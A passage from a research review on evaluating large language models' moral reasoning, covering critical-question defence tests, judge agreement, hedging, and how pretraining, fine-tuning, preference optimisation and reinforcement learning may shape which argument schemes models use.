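The ranking also depends on the measure. Claude and DeepSeek have the same average score, yet Claude failed about thirteen times as often. Claude's individual claims were among the most acceptable in the study, but it lost marks because they did little to settle the question.

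### How far to trust the scores

The two judges agreed in 89.6 per cent of pairs, and human review settled the other 352. The raw percentage overstates their agreement, because most defences passed and the judges would often have agreed by chance. If each had failed 18.2 per cent of defences at random, they would have agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Correcting for this gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.65, which is still good agreement.

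The judges disagreed most often about Claude and Llama, differing on 29.0 per cent of Claude's defences and 30.3 per cent of Llama's, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for each of the other seven models. Claude and Llama also produced about two-thirds of all the failures. Without them, the failure rate drops to about 8 per cent.

Claude's result calls for caution because Claude chose the schemes, wrote the questions and scored its own answers. GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences insufficient overall about as often as Claude did, so harsh self-marking probably doesn't explain the result. Claude could still have written questions that happened to be hard for its own arguments. Having another model write the questions would test this.

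Llama's missing answer markers also affect these scores, because the judges sometimes scored wrongly divided text. Rerunning Llama in a format that needs no markers would show how much of its failure rate remains.

Nobody reports having people score a sample of the defences on which the two judge models agreed. If both models share a bias, such as scoring confident prose too highly, checking whether they agree would not reveal it.

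### Reasoning was slightly easier to defend

Each model defended its reasoning and its justification separately. In all eight models that could be compared, defences of the reasoning scored higher on average, by 0.008 to 0.032 on individual answers and 0.008 to 0.041 on the defence as a whole. These differences are small. The individual answers in a defence get 18 ratings (six questions, three criteria), and the average advantage is equivalent to one of those ratings rising by less than half a point.

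The comparison also wasn't quite fair. Models usually can't see their earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back into the conversation before asking about it. A model could therefore see both its reasoning and its justification when defending the reasoning, but only the justification when defending the justification.

Length is a less likely cause. GLM's reasoning was the longest relative to its justification, but its advantage on the whole defence was the smallest. Claude's reasoning summary was shorter than its justification and still did better. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models leave trade-offs out of text written for users, and that those trade-offs help answer hard questions. To rule out the other explanation, researchers could paste the justification back in the same way and repeat the test.

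### Hedging and conceding

Defences with weak support were about as long as those with strong support, with median lengths of 738 and 767 words. But they used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" more often, at 13.4 per thousand words compared with 8.8 in the rest. Expressions such as "I think" and "unclear" were also more common.

Since Claude and Llama produced most of the failures, some of this difference could reflect their style. Comparing strong and weak defences by the same model would be a better test. The count also includes uses of "may" and "could" that don't express doubt.

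The judges also rated *commitment stability*, or how steadily a model held its position from one answer to the next. Open contradiction was rare, and the judges gave the lowest rating to only 2.1 per cent of defences. Far more often, a model kept its verdict but weakened it.

Narrowing a claim could be a fault or a virtue. Suppose a critic asks whether someone else could tell the hospital, and the model replies that the nurse needn't report the error if the colleague reports it before the shift ends. That is a sensible concession in the original dilemma, but it avoids the choice in the version where the colleague has already refused. The rubric records only that the model narrowed its claim, so both replies can lose marks.

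The researchers also allow conditional verdicts, so a model can give "report it unless the colleague does" as its first answer without penalty. A model that reaches the same position under questioning can lose marks for it. The test therefore favours models that include every exception in their first answer or never change their position.

Henselmans and colleagues searched for explicit concessions such as "you're right" but found none in 96.7 per cent of defences, so word counts couldn't separate good concessions from evasive ones. Argumentation theorists have long recognised that discussion is pointless with someone who avoids commitment whenever a question gets hard, or with someone who never changes their mind.

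### Including the people affected

Henselmans and colleagues propose giving the model a role and letting the people affected by its decision take part. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished reasoning alone from justifying a decision to people who can contest it. In a benchmark dilemma, nobody is there to accept a concession. If the colleague and the patient took part, the model could offer them a concession and they could say whether it was good enough.

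Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a similar difference between two kinds of dialogue. In persuasion, whether an argument works depends on how the listener ranks values, while in deliberation the parties look for a ranking they can all accept.

But acceptance is an imperfect test. The colleague would gladly accept an offer to keep quiet, and the patients whom a report might protect can't take part because nobody knows who they are. Another model could simulate their views, but Henselmans and colleagues cite evidence that such simulations still fall short of the standards for deliberation and representation.

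A simpler experiment could help in the meantime. After the model defends reporting an error, one critic says that hospital policy exempts harmless errors, and another says only "I really think you're wrong". If the model changes its position only for the first critic, it is responding to a reason, but if it does so equally for both, it is responding to pressure. People can run this test without agreeing on the right verdict, as long as they agree that the policy is relevant and the insistence isn't.

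### Can models write good critical questions?

If a model writes weak questions, a poor argument can survive them. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 4,976 questions about 220 passages from debates and online discussions. Some came from Walton's templates and others from Llama 3 70B. Journalists and fact-checkers sorted them into three groups:

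| Label | Meaning | Share | Example for the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | The answer could challenge an argument | 60.9% | Does anyone act on these reports? |
| Unhelpful | Valid, but unlikely to challenge anything | 23.2% | How long does a report take to write? |
| Invalid | Unrelated, too general, badly reasoned or not critical | 15.9% | What did the colleague ask the nurse to do? |

Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.54 in the final round of testing the guidelines. Models were much worse at applying the same labels. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller models judged new questions directly, none reached a kappa above 0.1 with people. Claude did better (0.57) when it only had to match each new question to one that people had already labelled, but about a third of the questions had no match.

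In a shared task using this dataset, teams had to produce three useful questions for each of 34 passages. In the winning entry, 69 of the 102 questions were useful, a score of 67.6. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning team's method, in which one model writes several candidate questions and another picks the best three.

The models usually wrote enough good questions but were poor at selecting them. In a development test, 55.9 per cent of questions chosen at random were useful, compared with 59.3 per cent of those the model chose. Using the correct labels to select from the same candidates could have raised this to 93.5 per cent.

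Telling the models which schemes a passage contained made little difference by itself (56.5 per cent of questions were useful, compared with 57.7 without). Combining questions written with and without the schemes raised the share to 62.4 per cent, which suggests that the two methods find different weaknesses. Henselmans and colleagues mainly used rephrased templates, so adding a few freely written questions, such as whether the patient should hear about the error, could make their test harder.

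These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably write better questions. It would still be wise to have people check a sample before trusting a model's choice of questions or its scores for the answers.

### How the instructions change the score

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill. The researchers took arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave a model either the premises or the conclusion and asked it to supply the other. Another model compared its answers with a reference list.

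Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. These scores are low partly because the prompt asked for every conclusion or premise the model could find, and models often listed several conclusions when the reference had one. They also split a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two, and could then get no credit for either half under the scoring method.

Kierans and colleagues therefore changed the instructions for a newer set of models. Telling a model how many premises to supply raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.510 to 0.662 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.488 to 0.665. Asking for only the single most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.667 but lowered Gemini's to 0.200. When all five models got the same improved instructions, their average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

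Removing the source passage often raised the models' scores and otherwise barely lowered them. The models probably knew these famous arguments already, so the test is weak evidence of whether they could reconstruct an unfamiliar one. The scores are also rough, because one person reviewed the reference arguments and the judge model's agreement with human ratings was only 0.52.

The same problem could affect critical questioning if the model isn't told whether a firm answer or a full list of caveats will score better. Researchers could run the test twice, the second time asking the model to end each answer by stating whether its verdict still stands and why. If Claude's failure rate fell sharply, much of its apparent weakness would be due to how it presents its answers.

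### From good answers to moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. They recommend adversarial tests as well as confirmatory ones because a model could reach good answers by imitating moral reasoning, which they call the facsimile problem.

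Henselmans and colleagues see their results as evidence against the strong version of this worry, that a model imitating an argument cannot defend its individual steps when challenged. The evidence is fairly weak, because critical questions are standard objections and the models' training text contains many replies to them. A model that can imitate an argument may also be able to imitate its defence.

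Passing the test shows that a model can give relevant and plausible replies to common objections without contradicting itself, so the test is useful for catching defences that rest on false premises or contradict themselves. Passing doesn't show that the verdict is right, since a skilled debater can defend either side. It also doesn't show that the model would reach the same verdict in a similar case. Henselmans and colleagues report that the same models failed coherence tests in another study, where they had to make moral decisions as agents.

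Passing the critical questions also doesn't show that an argument influenced the model's verdict. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at AAAI in 2026, reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 48 per cent collected justifications from models and 39 per cent judged the quality of the reasoning, but none tested whether the justifications were the real basis for the verdicts.

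Snoswell and colleagues think that models should be reasonable in the way that people in a diverse society expect one another to be. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them and treats similar cases alike, and any mistakes it makes are understandable. Critical questions mainly test whether the reasons are adequate.

They also recommend breaking moral justification into steps and comparing models with human experts at each one. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) partly do this with a framework in which a model turns a broad value such as loyalty into a rule for the particular case, then checks the consequences of each action against that rule. The open models they tested varied widely and were weakest at abductive reasoning, which means drawing the most plausible inference when the premises don't guarantee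 one.

An adversarial test of the nurse's case could contradict one of the argument's premises. After a model has defended reporting on grounds of patient safety, a researcher gives it the same dilemma in a new conversation but adds that the hospital throws reports away unread. A model that relied on the safety argument should now change its verdict or give a different reason, such as honesty. If it repeats that reporting will prevent the next error, it has failed to account for the new fact, even if it answered the earlier questions well.

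## Finding out whether training caused the pattern

Suppose a model ties a goal to a value in seven answers out of ten and keeps doing so when the facts change. Many parts of its training could be responsible, and some of the pattern may come from the study instead of the model. Nobody seems to have tracked how a model's use of argument schemes changes during training. The available evidence concerns related things, such as moral rationales, opinions and the variety of a model's answers.

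### What each cause predicts

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. Comparing them can narrow down the cause of the pattern, because each possible cause would change the pattern at a different stage.

| Candidate cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The model favours the same schemes before any post-training |
| Example answers | The change appears after supervised fine-tuning and follows the mix of schemes in the examples |
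| Preference optimisation | The change appears later, and raters' preferred answers use the scheme more than the rejected ones |
| Written behaviour guidelines | Rewriting the guidelines and retraining changes the mix |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | The mix changes even when the rewards are only for mathematics or code |
| The dilemmas | People who answer the same dilemmas are just as narrow |
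| The labeller | The pattern shrinks when people relabel the answers |

Several of these can be true at once. Pretraining might supply a mild preference that the example answers then strengthen.

The last two rows are worth checking first because they need no training runs. Henselmans and colleagues found a large share of value-based practical reasoning, but that result depends on one labeller and one kind of dilemma, so neither row is settled for it. Using the same dilemmas and labeller at every checkpoint removes most of the problem, but the labeller's error rates may still change if training makes answers shorter or more decisive.

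### Before post-training

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models, which have been through pretraining only, with their post-trained versions. They looked for directions in the models' internal activations that correspond to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, each direction separated the relevant posts from the others, though the weakest did only slightly better than chance.

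Post-training then strengthened the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B and the sanctity direction in Mistral 7B, and weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5 7B. So post-training doesn't have to teach a model what fairness is, but it can make fairness more or less prominent. These results tell us little about which argument schemes a model uses, since an appeal to fairness can use any of several.

*MoralReason* (2025) comes closer to examining the arguments themselves. It gave Qwen3-4B-Base dilemmas with a prompt that named no moral theory. The model's alignment score was 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 each for utilitarianism and deontology. Reinforcement learning that rewarded either utilitarianism or deontology then moved the model towards the rewarded theory. Rewarding virtue ethics had little effect, perhaps because the model already leaned that way.

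A base model can already favor some moral arguments over others, and a reward can change which ones it favors. If a study starts with the first post-trained checkpoint, researchers could mistake a pattern from pretraining for an effect of the example answers.

### From example answers to preference optimisation

Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that needs no reward model. Their score is positive for consequentialist reasoning and negative for deontological reasoning.

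| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Three models became more deontological and one, Instella, became less so. Samway and colleagues suggest that size may matter, since Instella is the smallest. But the other three come from the Allen Institute for AI, while Instella comes from AMD, so differences in the developers' data could explain the split just as well. The average change is about −0.06 with a standard error of 0.05, which is too uncertain to establish a general direction.

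All four models saved the larger group more often after DPO, a choice that a consequentialist would tend to favour, even though three of them gave fewer consequentialist reasons. This is consistent with a pattern across the models in the study, where those that appealed more to the equal worth of every life also saved the larger group more often.

The comparison leaves out the base models, so it can't show how much supervised fine-tuning had already changed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how that step changes models' opinions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two sets of example answers and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability that Llama-3-3B took a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it in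 the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of neutrality by only 0.01 and of support for immigration by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that training on example answers largely sets a model's stances and that ordinary preference optimisation rarely changes them. "Rarely" may be too strong, because two of the algorithms they tested raised support for action on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27. A third, DPO, moved stances by at most 0.13 on the three topics they report.

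The researchers' explanation for the smaller effects is useful for studying schemes. In the usual preference data, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stances, so the model learns little about which one to take. When they built pairs with clearly different values, preference optimisation did change the model's stances.

The same reasoning suggests measuring a "scheme gap":

scheme gap = share of preferred answers using the scheme − share of rejected answers using it

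If 70 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses use value-based practical reasoning, training on the rankings does little to directly reward the scheme. It does reward the scheme if the shares are 75 per cent of preferred responses and 60 per cent of rejected ones. Anyone can calculate this gap from public preference data without training a model.

Habits that a model learns from example answers can also survive later training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed several such habits through the released Tülu 3 checkpoints. DPO and reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened them, in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but generally didn't remove them.

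### The same method with different data

Checkpoints can show when a change happened, but not whether the training method or the data caused it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) comes closer to separating these two causes. The study covered 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family with three training routes. For each prompt in 15 tasks, 16 answers were generated and compared to measure how much they differed in meaning.

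| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

The percentages are shares of the base model's variety. Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods in the same order, but they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the Think examples came from only two teacher models while the Instruct examples came from more sources. The evidence is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost variety.

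Losing variety can be good when the lost answers are wrong. On school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got 49 to 61 per cent right on the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think. But Think also lost 78 per cent of its variety on PRISM, a set of questions about contested values that often have no wrong answer.

The models' wording often stayed as varied as before, or became more varied, while the meanings converged. A study that counted different words would therefore have missed the narrowing. Variety of meaning is also different from variety of argument scheme, so someone would need to label the schemes in the PRISM answers to find out whether that variety fell too.

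In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data directly. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both in either order.

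On the topics covered by training, all five routes exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If schemes behaved the same way, a model trained on examples in which 60 per cent of the arguments weigh values could weigh values in 70 or 80 per cent of its own arguments. A model could then have a narrow repertoire even if its training examples were not narrow. Whether schemes do behave this way is unknown, since choosing between two survey answers is much simpler than writing an argument.

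The effect of preference optimisation also depended on which training stage came before it. Imbalances grew least when GRPO followed DPO, and much more when the order was reversed. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced examples brought a biased model back to the middle, while DPO on balanced data left it about as biased as before.

Changes can also reverse during training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the share of unsafe answers on one benchmark fell from 39.0 per cent in the Olmo 3 base model to 3.0 per cent after Instruct's fine-tuning, then rose after DPO and ended at 3.9 per cent. Comparing only the base and final models would hide the rise. The study also warns that released checkpoints differ in both data and objectives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training a model to reason.

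### Reasoning models

That warning applies to Samway and colleagues' six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. The reasoning model was the more consequentialist in five of them, and the paper suggests that reinforcement learning may have made such models better at trading off numbers. But the pairs differ in several ways:

| Pair | Ordinary | Reasoning | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ 32B | −0.09 | 0.18 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |
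| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| Llama 3.1 8B and R1 Llama 8B | −0.08 | 0.26 | Fine-tuning on R1's answers |
| Llama 3.1 70B and R1 Llama 70B | −0.12 | −0.09 | Fine-tuning on R1's answers |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking off and on | −0.04 | 0.13 | A setting |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off and on | −0.23 | −0.01 | A setting |

The two Qwen 3 pairs use the same weights with thinking mode switched off and on, so a difference in training can't explain their results. The two smaller R1 models learned from another model's example answers. Only the other two pairs test reinforcement learning for reasoning, and they give opposite results.

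The difference across all six pairs is statistically significant (p = 0.041). Without the Qwen 3 pairs, the average difference barely changes, from 0.16 to 0.15, but the p-value rises to about 0.2. Samway and colleagues also prompted the two kinds of model differently. They told the ordinary models to reason step by step before deciding, but asked the reasoning models only for a decision and classified their deliberation. The results suggest that long deliberation contains more consequentialist rationales, but they don't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

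### Evaluators that prefer common arguments

Kim and colleagues found that models repeat each other's main arguments far more than people do. Preference optimisation can only reward what raters or reward models prefer, so the team tested six automatic evaluators. Two were reward models trained on human preferences, two were language models following common judging instructions, one judged argument quality, and one was a reward model for creative writing.

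They first compared essays whose main argument was unique with essays whose main argument other writers also used. All six evaluators favoured the shared arguments, in 59 to 75 per cent of debates for human essays and 62 to 72 per cent for model essays. Every result was statistically significant except the creative-writing model's result for human essays.

The researchers then compared 550 pairs of essays in which a person and a model made the same main argument. Five evaluators favoured the model's essay in 89 to 100 per cent of debates, while the creative-writing model did not clearly favour either. Most evaluators also favoured the model's version when given only the main argument, even after the researchers paraphrased the human one.

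A small preference of this kind could have a large effect if training repeats it. Suppose a model makes the common argument in half of its answers. It writes two answers, an evaluator picks one, and the model learns to imitate the pick. When only one answer makes the common argument, the evaluator picks it 70 per cent of the time. If p is the common argument's current share, its share among the picks is

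p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.7

The share rises from 50 to 60 per cent after one round, 70 after two and 78 after three. Real training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which would slow the rise.

Kim and colleagues say only that such evaluators "could reinforce" the narrowing. No evidence shows that these six evaluators helped train the five models in the study, whose developers mostly keep their reward models private. The influence could also run partly from models to evaluators, if the evaluators learned to favour the style from model-written text. Common arguments may also be better, as the argument-quality judge's preference for them suggests.

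The experiment also concerns an argument's content, not its scheme. An evaluator could prefer "reporting prevents the next error" to a more unusual prediction without preferring arguments from consequences to arguments from rules. To test for a preference between schemes, researchers could write pairs of defences for the nurse with the same verdict, length and tone but different schemes, and have the evaluators choose between them.

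### Moral ventriloquism

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes a broader explanation, which it calls moral ventriloquism. On this view, alignment training taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally leads people to reason that way. Its main evidence is that 86 per cent of the 13 models' answers fell in Kohlberg's top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent of people's answers. About half of people's answers fall in stage 4, where they appeal to law and social order.

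The thesis is that alignment training produced the style and that there is no matching reasoning behind it. The mismatch the study found between some models' choices and their justifications bears on the claim about reasoning. Testing the claim about training requires a comparison with models that haven't had alignment training, and all 13 models in the study had been through post-training.

The study does compare types of training by dividing the models into general-purpose, coding and reasoning models, and it finds no significant main effect of type on stage (p = 0.065). This is close to the usual 0.05 threshold, so a larger sample might show a significant effect. But even a clear null result wouldn't count against the thesis, because the same alignment training could have affected all three groups.

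The paper cites Qwen3-30B Coder as a partial control, saying that it received less training on moral answers and has lower stage scores than its general-purpose counterparts. But the Coder model's average stage is 5.33, which is equal to DeepSeek R1's and higher than those of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B (5.00) and GPT-4o (5.22). The Coder model's moral vocabulary is sparser, which is some evidence that training affects wording, but not that it raised the stage.

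Other figures in the paper also conflict. The paper measures how far each model's mix of stages is from the human mix, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one place it gives a range of 0.20 to 0.76, and in another it says that every model exceeds 0.60. The published shares of answers at each stage imply an average stage of about 5.1, while the averages for the 13 models imply about 5.4. These discrepancies don't undermine the finding that models mostly score high, but they make the finer comparisons hard to rely on.

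Pretraining is a plausible alternative explanation. The six dilemmas include the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife. Philosophers and psychologists have discussed both at length, often in the language of rights and principles, and a base model trained on those discussions might well produce text in the same style. Scoring base models on unfamiliar dilemmas would help separate the two explanations. The paper calls its conclusion a correlational inference.

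### Rewarding good moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* tests the effect of a reward directly. Gemma-4 4B wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing from an assigned ethical framework. The same model then compared the argument quality of every pair of answers twice, once in each order. An answer won only if the model picked it both times. Reinforcement learning then made winning answers more likely.

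The answers became more prescriptive between the first and second passes through the prompts. Words such as "must" and "should" became more common by about one standard deviation, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. Of the style features clearly associated with reward, 82 per cent moved in the rewarded direction. The change was mostly the same under all five frameworks. Kantian vocabulary even declined when the model had to argue as a Kantian.

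The trained model's judgement did not improve in the same way:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

This experiment is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers knew the starting point and the reward. It shows that rewarding argument quality can change how a model argues without improving its judgments, which is close to what the ventriloquism thesis describes. But the starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show where its original style came from. The researchers also trained only one small model, with one run per configuration.

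They also did not label argument schemes. Fewer "because" clauses and more obligations could mean that models argue less from consequences and more from rules, or that they make the same arguments in firmer language. Labelling the argument schemes in answers from early and late in training would show which explanation is right.

### Losing a consideration through unrelated training

Later training could also narrow a model's repertoire of moral arguments by displacing something it learned earlier. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general helpfulness examples and another on 5,000 coding examples.

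On 30 English questions about animals, the original model scored 60.2 per cent, the coding version 65.2 and the helpfulness version 35.7. Reinforcement learning produced a similar gap, with scores of 30.3 per cent after coding training and 15.4 after helpfulness training. The fine-tuned helpfulness model's answer to a question about culling wild horses on a farm covered costs and permits, while the coding model's answer also covered humane alternatives.

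The results for moral reasoning in general are much less reliable. In one run on 67 English dilemmas, the coding version led by 25.5 percentage points. In another run, with 67 English dilemmas plus Hindi and Malay ones, it led by only 2.8 points on the English dilemmas (p = 0.23).

Even the animal result has several possible explanations. The helpfulness model also did badly on control questions (22 per cent, compared with 56 for the original and 78 for the coding version), so it may have become worse at answering in general. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, which could also account for the difference. Without a third subject, such as mathematics, we can't tell whether helpfulness training does an unusual amount of damage or coding training does unusually little.

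For argument schemes, the study mainly suggests also training a copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text, as a control. If a model stops using analogies after fine-tuning, the new examples may not have discouraged them. The copy would show how much of the loss happens anyway.

### What written guidelines ask for

Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions for extreme cases. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat moral questions with humility and without dogmatism. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on fairly describing the significant views on contested questions.

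A model that followed the first document closely might weigh values often, while one that followed the second might present more arguments for each side. But neither document prescribes a particular argument scheme. Since value-based practical reasoning made up about seven in ten arguments across nine companies' models, no single company's guidelines can directly explain why it was so common.

One developer's guidelines could also shape other models indirectly, because companies sometimes train one model on another's answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, student models picked up a teacher's preferences even though their training text contained no explicit opinion questions. Patterns with any other origin could spread the same way.

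Omissions from the guidelines may matter too. Seawell and colleagues note that instructions for human raters don't cover compassion for animals, so the ratings don't reward a model for continuing to mention it.

An easy first test is to put a set of guidelines in an open model's prompt and see whether it uses different argument schemes. This would show how reading the guidelines can affect the model's arguments, but not how training on them did. To test the effect of training, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on answers written under different guidelines and compare the schemes they use.

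### The missing study

Testing whether training caused the pattern requires an open model with public training data and checkpoints, such as Olmo 3. The first step is to label the argument schemes in a few thousand example answers and a few thousand preference pairs. Counting how often each scheme appears in the example answers, and comparing its frequency in preferred and rejected answers, would show which training stages could plausibly have taught the pattern.

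The second step is to give every released checkpoint the same 200 dilemmas. Base models may continue the question instead of answering it. Showing them sample answers would also give them schemes to copy, so it is better to add only a neutral cue such as "Response:", as Bhatia and colleagues did, and to use the same cue for every checkpoint. People should label a sample of answers from each checkpoint to measure the automatic labeller's errors at each stage.

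With one answer per dilemma, a rise in a scheme's share from 60 to 72 per cent would be about 2.5 standard errors. A five-point rise would be too small to detect reliably.

The third step is to train new copies from the same starting checkpoint, changing one ingredient at a time:

| Ingredient | Version A | Version B | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 30% use value-based practical reasoning | 70% do | Verdicts, length and quality |
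| Preference pairs | The preferred answer argues from values | The preferred answer argues from a rule | Verdicts, length and tone |
| Evaluator | A reward model ranks the answers | Random ranking | The answers themselves |
| Guidelines | Writers follow guidelines that favour judgement | Writers follow guidelines that favour rules | The writers and the questions |
| Reasoning | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | The same amount of ordinary training on mathematics | The problems |

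Another copy should receive the same amount of training on unrelated text, as a control. Each version needs at least three runs with different random seeds, because runs of the same recipe can differ. With five pairs and the control, the minimum is 33 runs, which is realistic for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The order of the training stages may change the result, so researchers should take the comparison with the largest effect and repeat it with the stages in a different order.

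If the 70 per cent version uses value-based practical reasoning much more than the 30 per cent version, example answers *can* cause the pattern. To argue that they did cause it in the released model, researchers would also have to find a similar mix in that model's training data and see the change at the right checkpoint. If the base model already favours value-based practical reasoning and uses it about as often as all the trained versions do, pretraining becomes the leading explanation.

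The results would not necessarily apply to closed models such as Claude or GPT, whose data and training stages differ. But their developers could repeat the second step on their own checkpoints and publish the shares without releasing the models.
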